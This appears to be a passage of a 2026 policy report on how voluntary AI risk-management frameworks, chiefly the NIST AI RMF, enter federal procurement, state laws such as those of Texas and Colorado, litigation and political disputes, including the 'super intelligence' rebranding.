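The methods of federal AI purchasing changed less than its purpose did under the new administration. Vendors still hand over documents and test results, and contracts still give agencies the right to act on them. But an agency worried about bias in 2024 would have asked whether a system made more mistakes about Black applicants than white ones, while now it may ask whether a model treats politicians of both parties alike.

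Hickok (2026) criticises the December memorandum for letting vendors evaluate their own models and for giving existing contracts little scrutiny. It helps that an agency can ask a vendor how it tested for bias, but few purchasing officials could repeat the test. Like the hypothetical firm that produces only paperwork, a vendor may find it cheapest to describe its model well and change nothing.

A White House list of OMB's memoranda up to late June 2026 shows none on buying AI later than the December memorandum. That memorandum was still in force in October, when the Pentagon gave its purchasing staff templates for applying it. The templates cover which documents to request, what to tell vendors and what to write into the contract. Harper reports that the official who issued them called compliance mandatory but let each part of the department adapt the wording. The memorandum expires in December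 2027 unless OMB decides otherwise.

### The AI RMF in a draft contract clause

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that many agencies use, proposed a standard AI clause in March 2026. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would have required contractors to supply, on request, documentation "consistent with NIST AI Risk Management Framework guidelines" and with the Unbiased AI Principles.

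This requirement was mild. A contractor only had to hand over documents it already had, and a system card (a developer's published description of its product) could be enough. The AI RMF also sets no format for such documents, so officials would have struggled to decide which ones were inconsistent with it.

The same draft required contractors to disclose whether they had configured a system to comply with a "commercial compliance or regulatory framework" or with the rules of a government other than the federal one. That wording could easily cover ISO/IEC 42001, so a vendor might have had to declare that standard as a possible outside influence on its product while citing a different voluntary standard as proof of good documentation.

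GSA published a second draft in June, retitled to reflect its focus on protecting government data in large language models (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*). After more comments, the agency issued a final version as a temporary change to its own rules, effective October 19, with formal rulemaking to follow.

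*GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the final clause covers AI that the government buys, but not tools that a contractor uses only internally, unless a contracting officer decides otherwise. The clause requires "reasonable efforts" to make a model accurate and objective, and it drops the ban on embedding partisan judgments. A contractor has seven days to report a change that materially increases bias or weakens safeguards. The government can test a model for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend its use at any time. The article's summary mentions no duty to follow the AI RMF. *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) reports that contractors must still supply, on request, documents and testing methods related to the Unbiased AI Principles.

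Liu expects federal purchasing to spread AI practices much as it spread the Cybersecurity Framework, because the government is a major buyer and a federal contract improves a company's reputation with other customers. The government does have this influence, but so far it has used it mostly for other requirements. A company can sell AI to most agencies without having read the AI RMF, though some of the framework's advice may help it prepare the documents those agencies ask for.

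### Four state laws that use voluntary standards

States have given voluntary AI standards more legal weight than federal purchasing rules have. The table draws mainly on *Incentives or Obligations?*, Fryc's analysis for the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank.

| Law | What it offers or requires | Standards it refers to | Type of measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act | A defence for developers and users of AI that follow a framework | The AI RMF or another "nationally or internationally recognized" framework | Safe harbour |
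| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | Developers of frontier models must disclose whether and how far they use outside standards | "National standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices" | Duty to disclose |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developers must disclose how they "handle" the use of outside standards | Outside standards in general | Duty to disclose |
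| Montana's Senate Bill 212 | Organisations that use AI in critical infrastructure must have a risk management framework that considers outside standards | The AI RMF, ISO/IEC 42001 or a similar framework | Mandate |

Frontier models are the most advanced general-purpose AI models, so the California and New York laws apply to only a few companies. Both laws require developers to disclose how they use outside standards, so a developer could comply by stating that it makes little use of them. The disclosure is still useful because it is public and outsiders can compare it with the company's conduct.

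Of the four, only Montana requires risk management that takes standards into account. The duty is narrow, and the word "considers" is weak, since a power company could read the AI RMF, reject most of its advice and still have considered it. The law's main purpose is to limit government restrictions on the use of computers.

Republican governors signed the Texas and Montana laws. Conservative legislators had treated the Common Core's connection with Washington as a reason to repeal it, but in these two states they were willing to name a federal agency's framework, the AI RMF, in their own statutes. Both laws also accept alternatives to it, which probably made this easier. Colorado's law, since repealed, combined a duty to follow a framework with a legal defence.

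### A firm uses the Texas defence

Suppose a company in Texas sells software that scores people who apply to rent apartments. It follows the AI RMF, so it has written down what the software is for, tests it regularly and reviews its settings every three months. The case might develop like this:

1. During one review, staff discover that a manager has adjusted the scores to turn away applicants of a particular religion. Texas law forbids anyone to use AI with the intention of discriminating unlawfully.
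2. The company reverses the change, records what happened and checks which applicants it affected.
3. The state attorney general, who alone can enforce the law, learns of the case and notifies the company. It has 60 days to put the problem right and explain in writing what it has done.
4. If the attorney general still sues, the company argues that its own internal review found the violation while it was substantially complying with the AI RMF.
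5. The company has to prove this from its own inventory, test results, review schedule and record of the discovery.

The defence alone gives this company little reason to adopt the framework. Suppose it faces a 1 per cent chance each year of a $1 million penalty. A defence that always worked would save it an average of $10,000 a year, but the hypothetical hiring-software firm discussed earlier spent $400,000 a year following a framework. The company would need other reasons to spend that much, such as demands from landlords or fewer errors.

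The Texas law also protects a company that discovers a violation through adversarial testing or an outside complaint, so a company can qualify for this defence without adopting any framework. The defence applies only to cases under this law, so a rejected applicant could still sue under fair housing law, where the damages might be much larger.

### The bills proposed in 2026

Legislators in at least eight states proposed further uses of AI standards in 2026. Fryc sorts the bills by the existing law they most resemble.

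Frontier-model bills in Illinois, Utah, Tennessee and Nebraska borrowed from California's law. Some would have gone further by requiring developers to implement a framework based on outside standards, and several added a separate plan to protect children. Like California's law, the bills referred to standards in general terms and did not name the AI RMF.

Bills in Illinois, Maryland and Vermont were closer to the Texas approach but offered a more valuable reward, protection from product liability lawsuits. To earn it, a developer would have to test and audit its system in line with industry best practice and send the attorney general a data sheet on the system's intended uses, training data, foreseeable risks and test results. A business that only used the system could qualify more easily, by adopting a risk management framework that incorporated outside standards.

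Two other bills dealt with automated decisions about people. Washington's House Bill 2157 would have presumed that a company complied with the law if it followed the AI RMF or ISO/IEC 42001. New York's Senate Bill 1169 would have required a risk management policy that conformed to the AI RMF or another standard chosen by the attorney general.

All these bills were pending when Fryc wrote. They are evidence that legislators readily copy one another's wording, but a bill does not bind companies unless it becomes law, and most state bills never do. Counting the bills that mention the AI RMF would therefore exaggerate its legal force.

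### How a voluntary standard becomes evidence in court

A voluntary standard can affect a lawsuit even where no statute mentions it. Someone who sues for negligence must show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and so caused harm. The law rarely says exactly what reasonable care involves, so judges and juries look at what careful organisations in the same field do, and a published standard is a convenient record of that.

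Suppose the hospital's sepsis software misses more cases among patients with darker skin, and one of those patients dies. The family's lawyer could have an expert witness testify that the AI RMF recommends comparing errors across groups, and that the hospital never did so. If the hospital had made the comparison and found no difference, its own lawyer could use the same document to argue that it had been careful. Neither argument would settle the case, because the jury could decide that the framework recommends too much or too little for the circumstances.

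American courts have long accepted this sort of evidence. Fryc cites a 2000 case about a child injured on a school playground, in which a South Carolina appeals court called industry standards "often highly probative when defining a standard of care". In a 2012 case against the cruise company Royal Caribbean, a federal court in Florida held that advisory guidelines are admissible in a negligence case but not conclusive.

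Standards can also matter under strict liability, which makes a manufacturer responsible for harm from a defective product even if it took care. Most states let juries hear about industry standards when deciding whether a product was defective or its warnings were adequate, but some exclude this evidence. It is not yet settled how far this law covers AI. Plaintiffs have argued that chatbots are defective products in a case against Character Technologies, a chatbot company, and in similar lawsuits.

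Following a standard can also help a company avoid punitive damages, which courts award for especially bad conduct. But it doesn't protect a company that knew about a remaining danger and did nothing, as a 2008 Tennessee case against the carmaker DaimlerChrysler showed. This creates a problem for users of the AI RMF, who are supposed to record the risks they find. A hospital that recorded a high error rate and kept using the software would have produced the best evidence against itself. Lawyers might therefore advise a cautious client to look less closely for risks, which is the opposite of what NIST wants.

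Fryc's conclusion that the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001 are becoming "de facto legal requirements" is stronger than the precedents support. They involve playgrounds, ships, cars and other familiar products, and the one AI case cited is about whether chatbot makers should face product liability at all, not whether a company followed a framework. It is reasonable to expect courts to treat AI standards as they have treated standards for those products, but a new framework that few firms follow is weaker evidence of normal practice than a long-established safety code.

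Insurers could give companies a reason to follow the framework sooner than judges do. Liability insurers pay when their customers lose in court, so they have a reason to ask applicants how they test and monitor their AI systems. They could charge lower premiums to applicants that follow a recognised framework or refuse to cover those that don't. They could do this without a statute or precedent, as long as they believed the framework reduces claims. But until there are enough claims to test that belief, insurers may reward good paperwork more than safe systems.

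### Executive Order 14409 and the dispute over licensing

In June 2026 President Trump issued Executive Order 14409, which set up the first federal process for reviewing frontier models. It asks companies to let the government assess an unreleased model's capabilities and risks up to 30 days before they give it to trusted partners. Liu explains that the administration thought a longer review might slow innovation. The order rules out mandatory licensing and sets no penalty for companies that decline.

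Under the order, developers voluntarily give access to their models for review, whereas organisations that adopt the AI RMF manage risk in their own way. A developer could do either without the other. Some industry figures called the order a sensible first attempt, while critics considered it toothless. Soon after it came out, policy groups asked Congress to make the review compulsory.

Events that month cast doubt on how voluntary the arrangement was. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict what companies may supply to foreigners, to force the AI developer Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models became available again on July 1. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) calls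 the result a licensing system in practice.

The case for that description depends on what a developer can expect if it refuses. A licence is permission a company needs before it can sell something. If officials can use export controls to take a model off the market, and have recently done so, a developer has good reason to get their approval first, even though the order does not require it. An offer of review then works like relief from an existing penalty.

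On the other hand, the order disclaims licensing, export controls are a separate power the government already had, and OpenAI agreed to a request. One forced withdrawal and one limited release show that the government can intervene, but not that every developer needs its permission. The clearest test would come if a company declined the review and released its model anyway. If officials took no action against it, the process would be voluntary in practice as well as formally.

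Secrecy makes it harder to tell whether the framework is a licensing system. In early November the administration was refusing to release information about it, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026). An ordinary licensing system has published criteria, and a company that fails to meet them can usually appeal. If the framework is a licensing system, developers bear the burdens of one without those protections.

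### Claimed adoption and changed practice

Companies can be involved with AI standards without changing how they work. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists about ten organisations and standards processes that the company takes part in, including the international committee on AI standards, a consortium led by NIST, and the Appia Foundation, which OpenAI helped to found. The list is good evidence that OpenAI wants a say in what the standards contain, but it doesn't show that the company's engineers follow any of them.

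Other kinds of evidence come closer to practice:

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Membership of a standards body | The company takes part in drafting or discussion | Whether it uses the result |
| A public statement that the company follows a framework | The company is willing to be held to the claim | Which parts it follows, and how well |
| A certificate from an independent auditor | The organisation met the auditor's requirements at the time | Whether its AI systems cause less harm |
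| Records of a decision that changed after a test or review | The process affected at least one decision | Whether the organisation would have made the same change anyway |
| Fewer errors or injuries after adoption | The system became safer | Whether the framework was the reason |

OpenAI says that testing with the American and British government AI institutes led to "concrete improvements in our systems", including work on safeguards against the misuse of biology. The claim is plausible and fairly specific, but it is the company's own account, and OpenAI credits the joint testing rather than the AI RMF.

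Outside assessors may eventually be able to check more of these claims. The Appia Foundation plans to turn international standards and established frameworks into practical criteria that third parties can apply. An assessor could then report which criteria a company met or failed. That would be much more informative than a statement that the company "aligns with" a framework. But companies that helped write the criteria would have an advantage, so it will matter whether their critics have a real part in the drafting.

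Surveys can also mislead unless their questions are about particular actions. If a researcher asks whether a company "uses the AI RMF", one manager may say yes because a colleague once downloaded it, and another because the company tests every system against it. A better question is when the company last postponed or cancelled an AI system because of a risk review, and who made the decision. The researcher should ask engineers as well as compliance staff, because compliance staff have more reason to believe that the procedures work.

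Federal agencies should be easier to study than private companies. Most must publish a list of their AI uses every year, along with plans for complying with the 2025 rules and summaries of the practices they have waived. A researcher could compare these documents with how an agency handled a particular system, for example whether it tested the software before using it and whether anyone who appealed a decision got a human review. That would measure compliance with OMB's list of practices. It would be evidence about the AI RMF only where an agency had used the framework to meet those practices.

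## Observed conflicts: who has opposed AI frameworks, and over what

Opponents of AI frameworks have had their clearest success where a state made one compulsory. Colorado passed a law requiring companies to manage AI risk along the lines of NIST's AI RMF, then repealed it before it took effect. The White House has told NIST to remove some of the framework's content, but there is little sign of a campaign to abolish the framework.

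| Conflict | Who objected | To what | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revision of the AI RMF | The White House | Content on diversity, misinformation and climate change | NIST is working on a revision |
| The name "artificial intelligence" | President Trump; some Democrats reject the replacement | The name | New federal documents mostly use "super intelligence" |
| Colorado's 2024 law | Businesses, the governor, xAI and the Justice Department | A mandate | Repealed and replaced |
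| Federal limits on state AI laws | Senators of both parties, among others | A federal incentive | Defeated in Congress, then revived by executive order |
| Donors and AI companies in policymaking | Critics of both | Authorship | The argument continues |
| Reliance on voluntary safeguards | Campaigners for compulsory ones | The lack of a mandate | Proposals for inspection and a ban |

### The instruction to rewrite the AI RMF

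In July 2025 the White House published an AI Action Plan, a list of recommended policies. The plan calls for NIST to revise the AI RMF to "eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change", according to the unofficial copy in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). This appears under a heading about free speech and American values, next to a recommendation that the government buy language models only from developers who keep them free of ideological bias.

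Some of the references are easy to find. In Govern 3, one of the framework's 19 categories, NIST recommends that organisations give priority to "workforce diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility processes" when they manage risk. The category's first subcategory recommends a team that is diverse in discipline and experience as well as demographics. Another subcategory, Map 1.2, recommends demographic diversity among the people who work out what a system is for and whom it could affect.

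The other two subjects are harder to find in the framework. Under Measure 2.12, organisations assess the environmental impact of training and managing AI models, but the measure does not mention climate change. The govern and map functions do not mention misinformation. NIST therefore has to decide how broadly to interpret the instruction. It could take it literally, deleting a few phrases and leaving nearly all of the 72 subcategories alone, or read it broadly and perhaps also weaken Measure 2.11, which covers the evaluation of fairness and bias.

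The literal reading would change very little for the hospital with the sepsis software. The hospital would still compare the software's errors across groups of patients, because a warning system that misses sepsis in some patients does not work properly. The broad reading would remove a recommendation that the hospital's managers, and perhaps a court, could cite when someone asked why the hospital had or hadn't made the comparison.

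Soon after the plan came out, the law firm Arnold & Porter advised in its own *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) that companies relying on the AI RMF may have to supplement it if they still want to guard against the risks that NIST removes. They can do that or keep using version 1.0, because no federal law requires private companies to follow either version.

The instruction falls short of a backlash because the administration ordered an edit and left the framework in place. The text of the AI RMF is easier to change than that of the Common Core, because the president can direct a federal agency to revise its own document, while opponents of the Common Core had to win over dozens of legislatures and school boards. This also affects the states that have named the framework in their laws, since they have tied a legal defence or a duty to a document that the federal government can rewrite.

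### What NIST has published since

NIST's own pages do not show a finished version 2.0, although some websites report one. In June 2026 NIST was still offering version 1.0 for download, with a notice that it was revising the framework. In August it described the revised version as "in progress" and cited the Action Plan's instruction.

The mistake may come from companion documents called profiles, which apply a framework's general advice to one technology, sector or problem. None of them replaces the AI RMF. NIST published a profile for generative AI in July 2024, a year before the Action Plan. It later issued a preliminary draft of a profile on AI and cybersecurity, which it planned to discuss at a workshop in January 2026. In April 2026 it released a concept note for a third profile, for operators of critical infrastructure.

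Under NIST's numbering rules, a major revision would be version 2.0 and a minor one version 1.1, so the number will give readers a rough idea of how much has changed. NIST also promised a table listing the date and description of every change. If it keeps that promise, anyone will be able to check whether it deleted a few references or rewrote the advice around them.

NIST consulted the public on version 1.0 and has published the feedback it received. This revision started with a White House instruction about what to delete. Even if NIST consults the public on a draft, it has little power to reverse those deletions in response to objections.

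### From "artificial" to "super" intelligence

President Trump later changed the name of the technology itself. *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"* (Walker, 2026) reports that, in a speech to the United Nations on September 22, 2026, he complained that the word "artificial" made AI "sound fake". Walker notes that he had been looking for a new name during protests over data centres and growing concern about jobs, and had polled his social media followers about the options.

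A week later he signed an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (The White House, 2026), that tells federal agencies to write "super intelligence" or "SI" in their correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents. Dickey's *AI by any other name?* explains that the order uses the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence, so the new term covers the same systems. Agencies do not have to rewrite existing regulations or contracts. The president's science adviser had 60 days to propose legislation on whether federal statutes should change too.

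Researchers generally use "superintelligence" for a system that surpasses human abilities in almost every field, but the order's new definition of "super intelligence" also covers a program that sorts job applications. Readers of a federal document therefore cannot tell from the term alone whether it refers to a frontier model or simple office software.

NIST adopted the new term quickly:

- NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a topic page that the agency first published nine years earlier, had its new title by September 30.
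- On November 2 the agency announced NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a report on a meeting that had taken place in May, before the order.
- A week later NIST (2026) released a draft "SI Report" on attacks against machine-learning systems and how to defend against them.
- The agency's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had been known as CAISI. By November 24 NIST was using "CAISSI", the name that appears in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

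The AI RMF has been an exception, and the retitled topic page still listed it under its old name. But a revised framework would be a new federal document, so NIST may have to rename it. State laws that mention the "AI RMF" would then use a title that the latest edition did not. A court could probably work out what the legislature meant, but companies would want to avoid the legal costs of a dispute.

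Other agencies have been less consistent. *State Department orders 'super intelligence' wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026) describes an internal cable that extended the change to emails, speeches and job titles but left legal language alone. Yet *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that the State Department's web page on an international technology initiative used both terms in December. Half of the 12 science projects in an Energy Department announcement about "Super Intelligence" still had "AI" in their names.

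Some Democrats have refused to use the new name. California Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence" whatever the federal government calls it. Representative Ted Lieu predicted that from 2027 Congress would reserve "SI" for models at or near superintelligence. Trump called anyone who still used the old term "the enemy".

This exchange makes AI terminology more like the name "Common Core", which lowered Republican support for school standards when pollsters used it. If saying "SI" signals support for the president and saying "AI" signals opposition, a technical guide with either term in its title could divide people who agree about its advice. No experiment has yet tested this. The cases also differ because governors renamed the Common Core to protect the standards from opponents, while Trump renamed a whole technology and left the AI RMF's title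 unchanged.

### How Colorado made a framework compulsory

Colorado passed the country's first comprehensive state AI law in May 2024. It covered "high-risk" systems, meaning those that play a substantial part in important decisions about people, such as hiring, lending and insurance. The law required a business using such a system to run a risk management programme tied to the AI RMF, ISO/IEC 42001 or a similar framework, assess the system's impact every year, take reasonable care to avoid discrimination, and notify the attorney general if it found any.

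The law gave companies that followed a recognised framework a legal defence, which offered some protection if their systems still caused harm. Companies that ignored the frameworks risked breaking the law. The law therefore used both a mandate and a safe harbour to spread the same voluntary standard.

Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed the bill "with reservations", according to the law firm Ropes & Gray. He warned that it created a complex compliance regime and that a patchwork of state laws could hold back innovation and competition. Businesses lobbied hard for changes.

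| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | Polis signs the law and asks legislators to improve it before it takes effect |
| August 2025 | At a special session, rival bills fail and legislators postpone the law from February 1 to June 30, 2026 |
| October 2025 | Polis sets up a working group |
| December 2025 | A federal executive order singles out Colorado's law for criticism |
| March 2026 | The working group unanimously supports a replacement |
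| April 9, 2026 | xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sues to block the law |
| April 24, 2026 | The Justice Department joins the case on xAI's side |
| April 27, 2026 | A federal magistrate judge pauses enforcement, at the request of both xAI and the state |
| May 14, 2026 | Polis signs the replacement |

xAI argued that the law was too vague, that it forced companies to speak, that it regulated businesses in other states, and that its exceptions treated people unequally. According to LawFuel's *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act*, the Justice Department had never before tried to overturn a state AI law. It concentrated on the last argument, contending that the law's provisions on diversity classified people unconstitutionally.

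xAI objected to what the state would compel companies to do, and the Justice Department took up diversity, the subject the White House had told NIST to remove. As LawFuel describes the case, neither argued that the AI RMF was a bad guide to managing risk. The dispute about compliance programmes had become part of a larger one about how institutions should treat race and sex, much as the dispute about school standards became tied to President Obama.

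xAI's lawsuit can have had little influence on the new law's content. The working group published its proposal in mid-March, more than three weeks before xAI sued, and the legislature adopted that proposal "nearly verbatim", according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*. The lawsuit may well have helped the bill pass, since legislators who preferred the old law could no longer count on the state enforcing it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* lists both the litigation and long industry pressure as reasons for the change.

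The House passed the replacement by 57 votes to 6 and the Senate by 34 to 1. Robert Rodriguez, the Democratic senator who sponsored the 2024 law, also sponsored the new one. He described the original to reporters as "pretty aggressive" and said he might have been ahead of his time (CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026)). His support for replacing his own law makes party competition a poor explanation for its failure.

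The conflict counts as a backlash because organised opponents succeeded in reversing an enacted law. Unlike the revolt against the Common Core, it came mainly from businesses, the governor and a single well-funded plaintiff. Few Coloradans could have formed a view of the law from experience, since no company had yet had to comply with it.

### What the replacement requires

The 2026 law drops the risk management programme, the annual impact assessments, the duty of reasonable care and the reports to the attorney general. It also drops the legal defence. In their place it gives people more information about decisions that affect them.

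Suppose an employer in Denver uses software to rank job applicants. Under the old law, the employer would have spent most of its effort on internal work: running the programme, writing the assessments and checking for discrimination. Under the new one it must:

1. Tell applicants that it uses such software in its hiring decisions.
2. Send a rejected applicant a plain-language explanation within 30 days, including the part the software played.
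3. Let the applicant correct inaccurate personal data.
4. Offer a review, where commercially reasonable, by a trained person who has the authority to overturn the decision.
5. Keep records of its compliance for at least three years.

Under the new law, a rejected applicant will learn more about her own case than she probably would have under the old one. But the new law does not require the employer to check whether the software rejects more women than men. Shook, Hardy & Bacon note that legislators removed every reference to algorithmic discrimination and left the problem to existing civil rights law. The old programme was meant to produce evidence of patterns across thousands of decisions, which one applicant can rarely see.

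Lawyers disagree about whether the new law covers fewer businesses. Davis Wright Tremaine call its scope significantly narrower because it excludes many routine tools and low-stakes uses. LawFuel says it may cover more organisations because it removes some exemptions for federally regulated companies. Both can be right if the law applies to more companies but fewer of their activities.

The replacement law is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, but the court's pause on enforcement covers it too, and xAI has indicated that it may also challenge the new law. The attorney general must write detailed rules by the same date and has said he will not enforce the law until they are finished.

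Some of the old law's effects may outlast it. Many companies had probably set up risk programmes to prepare for the June deadline, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon, and they now have to decide whether to keep them. A company that has trained its staff and listed its AI systems might keep its programme because the work is useful, or because dismantling it would save little. Nobody appears to have counted how many companies kept theirs. A survey of them would be a good test of whether a mandate can leave lasting habits after a legislature withdraws it.

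### Why Texas kept its defence

Texas also rewards companies for following the AI RMF but has not had a comparable fight over it. A company that ignores the framework there loses only a possible defence, so it has little reason to pay for lobbyists or a lawsuit.

The two defences also applied to different duties. The Texas ban covers intentional discrimination, which most companies can be confident they do not intend. Colorado's duty of reasonable care could have exposed a company to liability if its software discriminated by accident. This made Colorado's defence more valuable, but it also gave businesses more reason to oppose the law.

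Shook, Hardy & Bacon thinks the loss of Colorado's defence matters less than it seems, because the new obligations are clear enough for a company to know whether it has met them. For example, following the AI RMF would not help an employer that failed to send the explanation within 30 days. Once legislators replaced a vague duty with precise ones, the state had less need to reward companies for following a risk-management framework.

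Two states are not enough to show that a safe harbour lasts longer than a mandate. Texas has a Republican government that wanted light regulation from the start, and its law has had less time to attract opponents. Still, the pattern matches the water industry's reaction to cybersecurity rules.

Legislators who want companies to use the AI RMF can impose a heavy duty, which gives companies a strong reason both to adopt the framework and to campaign against it. A light duty with a safe harbour provokes little opposition but gives companies little reason to adopt the framework.

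### Federal money for states that hold back

In 2025, Republicans in Congress proposed a ten-year halt to state regulation of AI as part of President Trump's main tax and spending bill. The Senate version would have made certain federal broadband funds conditional on states not enforcing AI rules. Engadget's *Trump's AI Action Plan targets state regulation and 'ideological bias'* reports that the Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1.

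The administration soon returned to the idea in its Action Plan, which recommended that agencies consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" when awarding discretionary AI funding, and limit the money if the state's rules might make it less effective. The plan also said the federal government should not interfere with "prudent laws that are not unduly restrictive to innovation", but did not explain how officials would distinguish prudent laws from burdensome ones.

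In December 2025 President Trump went further with Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (The White House, 2025). According to Ropes & Gray, the order criticised a "patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes" and cited Colorado's law as an example. It directed federal lawyers to challenge state AI laws that the administration considers onerous, and it revived the threat to broadband money for states that have such laws.

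This is a conditional grant, like Race to the Top, but it rewards states for not regulating. It could still affect the AI RMF, because a state that wrote the framework into a mandate, as Colorado did, would risk losing money. A state that offered only a safe harbour would have a better argument that its law was not a burden.

A state may also be able to challenge the condition in court. *South Dakota v. Dole* requires clear notice of conditions on federal funding, and a state could argue that it had no such notice of an AI condition because Congress created the main broadband programme in 2021 to extend internet access. It could also argue that rules on hiring software have little to do with laying cable. A claim of coercion would be weaker, because broadband grants are a small part of a state's budget compared with Medicaid.

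### A coalition unlike Common Core's

The 99–1 vote matched the margin by which the Senate condemned the history standards in 1995, when senators objected to the content of a national document. In 2025 they defended the states' freedom to write AI laws, including ones that name a NIST framework. The vote therefore defeated a federal incentive but did not damage AI standards.

Republican governors and attorneys general of both parties opposed the halt because they wanted to protect their states' powers. Safety advocates argued that it would disproportionately harm consumers, according to IAPP's *White House unveils AI Action Plan*. Conservatives who distrust large technology companies could agree with Democrats who wanted stronger regulation, because both wanted states to be able to act.

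The Common Core's conservative and progressive critics rarely worked together, but the opponents of the AI provision had an easier task. They needed to win only one vote, on one part of a bill, and didn't have to agree on what state laws should contain. That is a weak basis for a lasting movement, since the allies could easily split over a law like Colorado's.

The margin also exaggerates how united the senators were. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who had championed the provision, voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed. Senators often join the winning side once the outcome is clear. The vote is good evidence that hardly anyone wanted to be seen defending the provision that day, but it is less useful for judging how many would oppose a narrower one.

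Partisan positions on states' rights have also shifted. In the fight over school standards, many Republicans condemned federal money as a way to control the states. A Republican administration now uses federal money to discourage state laws, and Democratic governors are among those objecting. Complaints about federal pressure seem to depend partly on who applies it and why, so a future president who used grants to promote the AI RMF could expect opposition from people who accept the current funding condition.

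### Donors, companies and the charge of regulatory capture

Critics also question who funds AI policy work. In 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation backed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was funding fellows who worked on AI in congressional offices and federal agencies. Critics feared that this steered officials' attention towards distant catastrophes and away from present harms such as discrimination, and that it favoured AI companies with ties to the same circle of donors. Gates funding for the Common Core drew a similar complaint, because in both cases a wealthy donor had influence that voters could not remove.

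Supporters of such fellowships reply that Congress has few technical staff of its own and that the fellows answer to the offices where they work. Both points are reasonable, but a donor who never gives a fellow an instruction can still affect policy by choosing which subjects to fund. To show that this happened, a critic would need to identify a decision that would have gone differently without the money.

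Another complaint is that AI companies seek regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, accused the AI developer Anthropic of this in October 2025, saying it was stirring up fear to win regulations that would hurt smaller rivals.

A large company could sincerely support a costly rule and still gain from it, because compliance would take a larger share of a smaller competitor's revenue. The hypothetical hiring-software firm discussed earlier spent $400,000 a year following a framework. That would be 20 per cent of revenue for a company with sales of $2 million, but 0.04 per cent for one with sales of $1 billion.

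Anthropic answered that it wanted a national standard and that the California law it had supported exempts smaller developers. The exemption is a strong reply for that law, because a rule that applies only to a few of the largest companies is unlikely to protect them from smaller competitors. It is a weaker general defence, since legislators can later lower the threshold and customers may demand the same paperwork from all developers.

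The AI RMF is less open to these charges than most AI policy. A small company can ignore it until a law or contract requires its use. The feedback on its drafts is also public, so a researcher could check whether large companies' suggestions reached the final text more often than those of civil society groups.

However, NIST's open process has not protected the framework from political revision. Consulting many organisations does not give them the power to stop a later government from changing the text. These organisations also have less of a commercial stake in the framework than firms have in a technical standard they build products around, and few would lose sales if NIST deleted Govern 3.

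### Critics who think voluntary frameworks are too weak

Other critics object that companies can choose whether to follow any of this. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, a proposal from 2026, complains that companies decide for themselves which models are dangerous and how much protection is enough. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) would have the government treat advanced AI as it treats nuclear materials and dangerous germs, in three steps:

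1. NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories and other agencies set hazard levels for AI models and the safeguards that each level requires. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI, and the agencies would publish them within six months.
2. Independent examiners work inside the companies and check the safeguards, as federal examiners already do at large banks and nuclear power plants.
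3. Companies that hide known risks face legal consequences.

The case for this plan rests on incentives. A company that delays a dangerous model bears the whole cost of the delay, but if it releases the model and something goes wrong, the public bears most of the harm. Under a voluntary framework, the most careful company can also lose business to a careless one. A mandate for every developer would remove that disadvantage.

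The main difficulty is measurement. Officials can weigh plutonium, but a model's hazard depends on what people can do with it, and testers may miss an ability that a determined user later finds. In 2023 NIST listed the lack of agreement on reliable ways to measure AI risk among the field's main problems. Its November 2026 draft on "uplift", the extra ability an AI system gives a user, shows that the agency is still working out good practice for one such test. Six months would be a short time to turn this work into binding levels.

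Defenders of the plan could answer that regulators rarely start with perfect measurements, and that waiting for them lets companies set the limits. This is a fair point, especially for the most dangerous abilities, where a crude limit may be better than none. It is less persuasive for everyday systems such as hiring software, where the harm is smaller and a wrong limit would affect many more businesses.

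Campaigners also doubt that companies will keep to the frameworks they write for themselves. Bilge (2026), in *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI*, published by the campaign group ControlAI, cites a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had dismantled the team that judged whether its models were too dangerous. The company had recently announced that it could no longer rule out that one of its models had "critical" cyber abilities, the most serious rating in its own framework. Dismantling the team doesn't prove that the assessments stopped, since other staff may have taken them over. But outsiders had no vote on the change, and a company can also rewrite a framework that it wrote itself.

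This complaint is about a company's private rules, which have a different author and purpose from the AI RMF. It applies to the AI RMF only in that NIST has no inspectors and cannot penalise a company that falsely claims to follow its advice.

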